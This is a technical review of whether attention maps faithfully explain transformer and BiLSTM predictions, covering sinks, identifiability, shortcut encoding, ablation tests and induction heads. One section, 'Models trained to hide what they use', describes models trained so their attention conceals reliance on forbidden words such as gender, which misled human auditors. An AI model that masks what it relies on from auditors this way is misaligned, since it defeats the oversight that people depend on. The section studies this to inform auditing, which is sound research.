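Vision transformers often put heavy attention on a few patches with unusually long vectors. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that these patches led to the invention of register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image. The network can use the registers instead of repurposing patches, and anyone drawing an attention map can leave the registers out.

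These patches may do more than language-model sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a sink as either an empty position or a place where the model stores information for later. In a text-generating model, a fixed beginning marker cannot store anything about the prompt, because it never attends to later tokens and so has the same vector every time. An image patch can attend to the whole image, so it could store information about all of it. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) cites evidence that editing sinks in image-generating transformers changes the picture, so a heavily attended background patch is not necessarily empty.

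In the robot-control model, 12 patches received 31.9% of all the attention to the camera images, which made the attention maps unreadable. Its developers added registers and sinks partway through training. They initialised the registers with the position embeddings of the most heavily attended patches, then overwrote those patches' embeddings. Afterwards the maps followed the grippers and the objects, such as a bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for.

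Such a map is more plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks from models that answer questions about images. In the models with full attention, the freed attention went to the sink in the text instead of the relevant object, and the answers stayed nearly the same. The change would still have affected methods that use the map to crop images or locate objects.

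### Checking a map for sinks

A sink usually appears as a bright vertical stripe in an attention map, because almost every row has a high weight in the same column. An analyst can check for one by running several unrelated inputs to see whether the same position stands out each time. The next steps are to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, and to remove the token to see whether the output changes. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* applies similar tests to robot-control models before calling a heavily attended token a sink.

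Checking only the first token can miss other sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that two tokens from DeepSeek-14B's chat template (the fixed text that surrounds a user's message) look ordinary until layer 22 and then behave much like the first token. Sinks also occur outside text-generating models, including in BERT and vision transformers, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026).

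Leaving the sink out of the figure and rescaling the other weights can be misleading. If a head gives 0.98 to the sink and 0.015 and 0.005 to two words, rescaling changes the words' weights to 0.75 and 0.25, which looks like a strong preference in a head that is almost off. It is better to keep the original weights and state the sink's share next to the map.

### Deep layers mix the tokens

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of each position's vector in BERT still comes from its own input token. They took the gradient of each position's vector $e_j$ with respect to every input embedding $x_i$ and calculated each input token's share of the total gradient length:

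$$c_{ij}=\frac{\|\partial e_j/\partial x_i\|}{\sum_k\|\partial e_j/\partial x_k\|}$$

A token contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would be about 1.7% each. In the last two layers, a position's own token was still the largest single contributor about 70% of the time. The word printed beside a position on an attention map is therefore usually the best single label for it, but most of the position's vector depends on other tokens.

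Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the input token from each vector in the last layer, and it picked the right token from those in the same input 93% of the time. This is consistent with the mixing, because a vector can contain enough information to identify its word even if a head that attends to it uses only the information about the rest of the sentence.

If an attention map highlights a position in a deep layer, the same gradient calculation shows which input tokens that position depends on. In BERT, most of the contribution from other tokens came from close neighbours, so it is safer to say that a head draws on a phrase than on a particular word. The classification token is an exception because it takes in information from further away. These contributions are measured with gradients, so showing that a particular word mattered still requires a test that changes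 the word.

### Different weights can give the same output

In the three-token example, the values are 0, +2 and −1, and the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an output of 0.5. The weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 also give 0.5, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but token 2 now ranks first instead of token 1, and the other two tie. The weight on token 1 could be anything from 0 to 0.75 if the other two weights were adjusted to keep the output at 0.5. Later layers receive only the output, so these changes would not affect them.

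Brunner and colleagues proved that this is common for long inputs. A head's output has as many entries as a value vector, $d_v$, and each entry puts one constraint on the weights. The requirement that they add up to 1 is another constraint. With $n$ tokens, the weights can therefore vary in at least

$$n-d_v-1$$

independent directions without changing the output, whenever this number is positive. In the example it is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. If nearly all the weight is on one token, however, there may be very little room to move.

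Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the three-token example, both sets of weights reduce to 0, 0.2 and −0.1. In BERT, effective attention matched the raw weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens and differed more as texts got longer. It also removed the peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers, as one would expect if those tokens act as sinks.

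Effective attention scores can be negative and need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that stays a probability distribution. A token that scores 0 can also still have influence. Token 1 scores 0 here, but deleting it changes the output.

The proof also overstates how much freedom a head has. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out that the queries and keys must be able to produce the alternative weights. A 128-by-128 table of scores comes from queries and keys with only 64 entries each, which rules out many tables that would give the same output. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues claimed, but still not unique in general. One of their solutions is to make the value vectors as long as the token embeddings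 and add the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. On ten text-classification data sets, their more identifiable models performed about as well as standard ones.

The head computed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and used them to produce its output, so they are a true record of that step even if other weights would have given the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar point in 2019 about experiments that swap attention weights, calling attention "an explanation, not the explanation", as quoted by Lopardo and colleagues.

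Non-uniqueness undermines any claim based on the ranking alone. Token 1 had twice the weight of token 2, but the prediction would have been the same if their ranking had been reversed. Before relying on a ranking, a researcher should compare the number of tokens with the length of the value vectors. If there are more tokens than entries in each vector, it is worth checking whether the same tokens stand out in effective attention.

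### The weights can carry the answer

An attention map can also mislead when the highlighted token does affect the prediction. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that attends to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The layers after attention can then predict the label from which end of the review has the weight, regardless of what the words mean. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

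In one demonstration, researchers trained classifiers on film reviews, adding four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The model computed the query from the whole review but could attend only to the first five words and the added tokens. If attention picked out informative words, the added tokens should have received almost none.

| Reviews | A | B | C | D | Total on added tokens |
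|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |

The query was computed from the whole review, so the model could determine the sentiment at that stage and encode it in the choice of letter to attend to. Bai and colleagues suggest that "A" came to represent positive reviews because its word vector is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad". With a more complex network after the attention step, the added tokens still received 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

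Deleting "A" from a positive review would probably change the prediction, so an ablation test would appear to confirm the map, even though the evidence came from words that the map doesn't show. The experiment strongly favoured encoding the label in the attention weights, since five opening words reveal little about a review, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary transformers do the same. A useful check is to average the weights on punctuation, special tokens and fixed positions separately for each class. If those averages differ sharply between classes, the weights may be encoding the label.

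Bai and colleagues propose two ways to prevent the shortcut. The first trains the later layers with random attention weights, freezes those layers, and only then trains the attention layer, so that the two cannot learn to pass information through the pattern of weights. The second gives some training examples more importance than others, so that the pattern of weights is no longer associated with the label. They report that both methods improved explanations, although they tested them on a separate model that selects words to explain a classifier. Both methods require training, so neither can correct the attention maps of a model that has already been trained.

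### Other parts of the network can do the work

A transformer may also solve a task without needing any particular attention pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using strings of nested brackets such as "[()]". To choose the right closing bracket, a person would look for the last bracket still open, and earlier work had found attention heads that seemed to do this.

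Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head. A matched pair like "()" doesn't affect what comes next, so it is enough for the contributions of its two brackets to cancel in the second layer's attention output. The feed-forward network can then compute the answer from what remains. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including a uniform one that gives every earlier token the same weight. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, the model was still over 99% accurate.

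Ordinary training didn't favour the readable pattern either. Two-layer models with one head per layer all predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not pick out the last open bracket. Maps also varied between models trained from 40 random starting points. For one test string, the sum of squared differences between two models' attention weights averaged 2.20 with information about token positions and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random maps. The average fell to 0.24 when the first layer was replaced with a fixed one that supplied each bracket's type and depth, so a more constrained design can make maps much more repeatable.

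These models were small and the language was artificial. But Lopardo and colleagues cite a similar result for models trained to learn the topics of documents, where uniform attention came close to the best possible performance because other parts of the model compensated.

An attention map from a single trained model is weak evidence about how a task has to be solved. Training the model several times shows whether the pattern recurs, and training it with uniform attention shows whether the task needs the pattern. Neither experiment shows whether a particular trained model relies on its attention weights. Even if a model trained with uniform attention does well, a model trained normally may fail when its attention weights are made uniform afterwards, because training has fitted its later layers to the original weights.

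## Testing whether attention explains a prediction

In 2019, several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, and they reached different conclusions. Most used an older design than the transformer, in which a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions) produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a classifier turns the sum into a prediction. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so the weights are easy to change in an experiment.

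### Comparing attention with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, they should rank words in roughly the same order as gradients and leave-one-out scores do. They measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives the average τ between attention weights and each of the other scores, with a range where the average differs between the two classes.

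| Data set | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Separate word vectors, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

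The last column comes from a simpler model that computes each word's vector from that word alone. Its correlations are much higher, which suggests that the BiLSTM's mixing of words causes much of the disagreement. But part of the gap comes from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so in the simpler model a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with attention was still about 0.375 higher in the simpler model.

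In the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. This made attention look like the unreliable one. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, checked whether the pattern holds for other methods and for a transformer. They used a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and took the BiLSTM's raw attention and DistilBERT's attention rollout. These are the average values of τ on long film reviews:

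| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Two versions of SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

In the BiLSTM, the post hoc methods mostly agree with each other but not with attention, as in the earlier study. In DistilBERT, hardly any two methods agree, even when both estimate the same SHAP scores. The exceptions are pairs in which one method's code builds on the other's, with τ around 0.5. A low correlation with LIME is therefore not evidence against attention in a transformer, because integrated gradients would also correlate poorly with LIME.

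Rank correlation can also miss agreement that a reader would notice. In one review sentence, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01, because τ counts every pair of words equally even though many of the words hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that noise from these unimportant words may lower their correlations, but point out that it should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much.

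Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention, and should ask people whether an explanation fits their intuition for the task. The first recommendation is convincing, but the second would measure plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg rejected as a test of faithfulness. Leave-one-out is also worth separating from the other reference methods, because agreement with it has a definite meaning. *Order in the Court* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, lists Abnar and Zuidema's tests of attention flow among those that rely on agreement. But Abnar and Zuidema's main reference was a form of leave-one-out, so agreement meant that the attention flow map predicted the effect of replacing single words.

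### Changing the weights of a trained model

A more direct approach is to change the attention weights and see whether the prediction changes. Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's word vectors and classifier as they were and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. For many texts, the median change in output was small even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. For a classifier with two classes, the search is

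$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\hat y(\alpha')-\hat y(\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that have no words in common. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The alternative weights highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

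The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are strong evidence for the diagnosis, so the model has to attend to them.

Finding that random shuffling of the attention weights barely changes the output is stronger evidence against attention as an explanation than finding, by search, different weights that give the same output. Suppose that every word's vector gives a value of 2 after the output layer. The output is then 2 whatever the attention weights are, so an attention map explains nothing about the prediction. A recurrent network can come close to this by spreading the same information over all its vectors, and random shuffling detects it. The search can pick special weights for each text, and a long text usually has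 many sets of weights that give the same output, so the search could succeed even when the model depends heavily on its attention weights.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the layer's weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. They then reran the classifier and counted how often the predicted class changed, which they call a decision flip. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

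In models whose final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the data set. Removing a random sentence changed it in roughly 2 to 5%. The highest weight was therefore better than chance at identifying a sentence that affected the decision, but the models usually made the same decision without that sentence.

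They also removed items in order of attention until the decision flipped, since a good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they ranked items by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without such an encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better. Ranking items by the product of attention and gradient often needed the fewest removals.

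This is a lenient test of attention because it checks only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, so a failure is serious. Passing doesn't show that the corresponding words mattered, since a recurrent encoder may have moved their information to other vectors.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

The search for alternative weights is based on the assumption that an explanation should be exclusive. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same prediction, so a map that highlights one of them is misleading.

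Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) raise two objections in *Attention is not not Explanation*. First, a model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so inserting other weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Second, a prediction can have several explanations, and finding another one doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter do accept exclusivity as a reasonable demand on anyone who claims that attention shows how the inputs led to the output.

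The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace concede that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. The disagreement is easier to settle for a specific claim. "The model gave most of its attention to this position" is true whatever prediction other weights would give. "The model called the review negative because it attended to this position" implies that attending elsewhere would have changed the result, so alternative weights that keep the prediction count against it, unless the text contains the same evidence twice. People who publish attention maps usually seem to mean the second claim, so they need to test it.

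### Retraining the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that retrain the model instead of overwriting its attention weights. The simplest trains it with uniform attention, where every word gets the same weight. The F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, another set of news texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both data sets, since attention can't explain much about a task that doesn't need it. Attention had also correlated least with gradients on 20 Newsgroups, so that weak correlation is little evidence about models that do need attention. The F1 score fell further on long film reviews (0.902 to 0.879) and on the diabetes data set (0.775 to 0.706).

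They then trained the ordinary model from eight different random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. Attention hardly changed on the one-sentence reviews but varied widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights found for those notes are less remarkable than they first appear.

The hardest test was to train a complete second model, $a$, to imitate the predictions of the original model, $b$, while attending to different words:

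$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours different attention. On all four remaining data sets, this training produced models about as accurate as the originals whose attention differed by an average JSD of 0.41 to 0.51. Models can therefore learn alternative attention without anyone inserting weights by hand, although the per-text search had found much more extreme differences for the same change in predictions. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the same training failed to produce different attention on question answering and on inference between sentences.

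To compare the quality of different attention weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processes each word separately. The network had to use these fixed weights when adding up its word scores. Weights that pick out informative words should improve its predictions. The table shows the network's F1 scores with each set of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
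|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary weights helped on every data set. The alternative weights came from a model that imitated the original's predictions, but they did worse than uniform weights on both sets of film reviews, so they were poor guides to which words were useful. This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words. The BiLSTM had read the whole text before it computed the weights, so its choice of words to highlight could itself encode the answer, as the letter "A" did in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The simple network could use that signal too.

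### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor may want to use an attention map to show that a model ignores something, such as a person's gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to defeat this use. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\alpha_i\Big)$$

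The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 1. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians, where gender words helped because most surgeons in the data were men. In another, the forbidden words made up an entire film review, and the only permitted text was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The table shows the results for a version of BERT trained to lower the highest attention that any head gave to the forbidden words.

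| Task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on them | Accuracy, with penalty | Attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% | 97.1% | under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 96.2% | 90.7% | under 0.01% |
| Admission, from reference letters | 68.2% | 74.7% | 28.9% | 76.7% | 0.6% |

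On the sentiment task, the model would have had to guess without the forbidden words. It was still right 90.7% of the time, so it must have used those words.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how the information reached the prediction in two simpler models. In a BiLSTM trained to identify gender, the recurrent layers had copied information from the pronouns into neighbouring words' vectors. Over 99% of predictions were still correct when the attention on the pronouns was set to exactly zero. A model without recurrent layers couldn't copy information this way, but it learned longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, should help reveal the longer vectors but not the copying.

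Manipulated attention maps also misled people in a small study. Three graduate students looked at attention maps from BiLSTMs that predicted occupation. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but none when they saw manipulated attention, even though the manipulated model was about as accurate and still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals.

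In translation too, attention to the corresponding source words was partly optional. The penalty cut their share of attention from 20.6% to 1.1%. BLEU, a score for translation quality, fell from 24.4 to 20.6 but stayed above the 18.5 of a model with uniform attention.

These results mean that a low attention weight is never enough to show that a model didn't use a word. The only way to support that claim is to remove or change the word, along with anything that could stand in for it. The results don't show that models hide information without being trained to.

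### What carried over to transformers

The survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) lists the studies in the debate. Only nine of the 22 that ran experiments included a transformer. Neither Serrano and Smith nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested one, so their numbers don't apply directly to models with many layers and heads.

Some of the findings also hold for transformers. Attention correlates weakly with other methods in DistilBERT too, although the weak correlation no longer counts against attention in particular. Brunner and colleagues proved that BERT's heads can often produce the same output from different attention weights, and the penalised version of BERT shows that a transformer can use information that its attention weights don't reflect.

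The need for attention is harder to test in a transformer, because attention is the only way for tokens to exchange information. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, therefore kept the exchange but made it the same for every text. They ran each head on many texts, averaged its attention matrices entry by entry, and used this average instead of the head's own weights. They then froze the model and trained a new classifier on top of it. Here are the scores for the smaller of two RoBERTa models, a close relative of BERT:

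| Task | Original attention | Average attention | All attention set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Replacing the attention in all heads with fixed average matrices lowered performance by a relative 8% on average across six models and six tasks, and replacing only half of the heads usually made almost no difference. For finding names, nearly all the benefit of attention comes from a fixed pattern. In about 90% of RoBERTa's average matrices, tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% of the matrices put most of their weight on special tokens. A map that looks the same for every text can't explain why two texts got different labels, so it helps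 to plot a head's average map next to its map for a single input.

The 8% figure reflects how much useful information survives in the changed model, not whether the original predictions would survive, because the new classifier could adapt to the change. The models lost considerably more at predicting masked words, the task they were originally trained on. Models that scored higher to begin with also lost more, so newer ones may depend more on input-specific attention.

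In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of open text-generating models from the Llama and Qwen families. They removed one sentence at a time from reading questions with yes-or-no answers and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer. One model's attention to each sentence closely matched the other model's, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90 (1 is a perfect linear fit). But it barely predicted how removing a sentence affected the other model's answer, with a median $r^2$ of 0.005. The removal effects in one model predicted those in the other much better, with a median $r^2$ of 0.40.

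This comparison is somewhat unfair to attention because removal effects can be negative and attention weights can't, so even weights that tracked the size of every effect could correlate poorly with the effects. The size of the change in the model's final vector, which also has no sign, did only a little better, with a correlation of 0.065. The result still shows that different models can have very similar attention maps that don't predict what happens when a sentence is removed.

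### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion tests, like the masking test that Chefer and colleagues used, remove the highest-scoring tokens first. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the highest-scoring tokens first, so the prediction should recover quickly if the ranking is good. Researchers usually summarise the result as the area under the curve of the prediction as tokens are removed or added. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction changes when the important tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how well the prediction is preserved when only those tokens remain. Unlike the experiments on attention weights, these tests work for any ranking and cover the whole computation from the input onwards.

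The main problem with tests that remove tokens is that the damaged inputs are unlike anything in the training data, as Bastings and Filippova warned, so the prediction may change only because the text has become strange. Removing the same number of random tokens gives a baseline for this damage but doesn't completely correct for it, since some rankings may leave stranger texts than others.

A softer version removes each token with a probability that depends on its score. For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time and otherwise has it replaced with a zero vector. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version is also biased, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average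 and attention kept 17. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.052 for attention. They also beat every other existing method in the comparison.

Their remedy is to make every method keep the same expected share of tokens, $\pi$. They raise each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each set of scores so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to attention weights.) Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would keep 60% of the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which would keep 42% without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. For comprehensiveness, they apply the same adjustment and then remove tokens with these probabilities instead of keeping them.

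On five data sets, they tested raw attention from the last layer, random scores and seven other methods, including their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients, value vectors and a version of attention. A higher result is better in both kinds of test.

| Model | Test | Attention | Random | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Sufficiency | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.505 (DeepLIFT) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 (Grad-ELLM) |
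| Mistral, 7B | Sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.467 (two gradient methods) |
| Mistral, 7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 (Grad-ELLM) |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Sufficiency | 0.619 | 0.510 | 0.619 (attention) |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.416 | 0.377 | 0.420 (Grad-ELLM) |

(DeepLIFT scores inputs by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input. The 70B comparison left out one of the seven other methods.)

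Attention does better here than the 2019 dispute would suggest. In sufficiency, it clearly beats random scores in all three models and is close to the best method. It loses to random scores only in comprehensiveness on the smaller Llama, and that loss comes from one data set of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, whose scores are several times larger than the others. Averaged over the other four data sets, attention gets 0.57 and random scores get 0.50. Grad-ELLM's lead also calls for some caution, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers separately for each model and data set, based on results in this same test.

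The ordinary deletion test supports the same conclusion. It removes 5% of the tokens at a time and measures how often the predicted class changes. On Mistral, attention had the best average of all the methods, 0.302 compared with 0.238 for random scores.

Controlling the number of retained tokens makes the comparison fairer, but a text with some embeddings set to zero is still unlike real text. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need more context than a few important words or because the methods rank the top words badly.

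They also repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that removing a token took away only its content. Attention still beat random scores on average, but several gradient methods did consistently better, as one would expect if some heavily attended tokens contribute little content.

### A minimal sequence of tests

Before testing, a researcher needs to settle the claim and the exact method for computing the attention map, and set aside examples that were not used to choose heads or layers. The tests below start with the one that requires the fewest resources.

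1. Replace the attention of the mapped heads with uniform weights or their average over many inputs, without retraining anything. If the predictions stay the same, the map can't explain them, and there is no point in continuing. If they change, the model depends on those weights, although some of the damage may come from giving the later layers a pattern they never saw in training.

2. Remove the tokens with the highest scores, then the same number of random tokens, then the same number chosen by a gradient method. Do this for several fractions of the input and with at least two ways of removing a token. If attention does no better than random, the map doesn't identify the tokens that matter. If it beats random but loses to gradients, it contains some information, but the gradient ranking is the better one to publish. If the winner depends on how the tokens were removed, the test hasn't settled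 the question.

3. Remove or swap tokens that got little attention but could plausibly matter, such as pronouns or the labels on an X-ray. If the prediction changes, the map has missed an influence. If it doesn't, other tokens may still carry the same information, so remove those as well before saying that the model ignores it.

4. Train the model again from several random starting points and repeat the map. If the same tokens stand out, the finding probably holds for models trained in this way. If they don't, it applies only to the one model.

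5. If the claim is that the model had to attend where it did, train a second model to make the same predictions with different attention. If this succeeds, the claim is wrong for that architecture and task. If it fails, the claim gains only limited support, because a different training method might still succeed.

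## Using attention to study how language models reason

A language model works out an answer over many layers, and often over a hundred or more sentences of written reasoning. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so tracing the reasoning requires studying attention. But an attention map shows only where information came from, not what that information was or what the feed-forward networks did with it.

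### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues call the two separable parts of a head its circuits. The query-key circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head looks, and the output-value circuit, $W_OW_V$, determines what it writes into the residual stream. At token $i$, the head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $x_j$ is that token's vector. Two heads could have the same $A$, and so identical maps, but opposite effects, with one raising the probability that the attended word comes next and the other lowering it. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised it, so they worked as copying heads.

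The split between the circuits also produces errors that no attention map shows. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind", as in "keep … in mind", and also attends from "at" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "bay". The head's output depends only on the attended word, "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the parameters of their one-layer models.

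### Induction heads step by step

An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just reached a second "D". In a two-layer model, the prediction of "urs" takes three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the first "urs" attends to the "D" before it. It writes information about that "D" into the residual stream at "urs".
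2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "D". The query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by D", so the head attends to the first "urs".
3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies "urs", which raises its score as the next token.

The important part of the attention score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ is

$$s_{ij}\approx x_i^\top\,W_Q^\top W_K\,W'_OW'_V\,x_{j-1}$$

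where the matrices with a prime belong to the previous-token head. The score depends on the token before $j$, although the map shows the weight on $j$ itself. If the text contains no earlier copy of the current token, the head attends to the first token, which serves as an attention sink.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of language doesn't help there, but the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked from the parameters that the query-key circuit matches similar tokens and the output-value circuit copies them.

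The induction head's map is informative because it highlights the token that the model is about to predict. The previous-token head's map is misleading on its own because it seems to show only that the head attends to the preceding token. Gradients can miss the connection too. When the induction head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in that token's key hardly alters the weight, so gradients may attribute little of the prediction to the "D" that made the match possible.

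### Heads over the full range of text

Researchers often choose a head because it does something recognisable on one task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the AI company Anthropic that shows a head's attention across a broad sample of text, and they use it on the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool also breaks down an attention score into pairs of features, an approach that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A separately trained network finds these features, which are patterns in the model's internal vectors that usually respond to something people can describe.

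One induction head in Claude matched sounds instead of tokens. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied it. The query side carried the feature "-ea sound at line end", and the key side carried "newline after an 'ee' sound". The output-value circuit worked as in ordinary induction.

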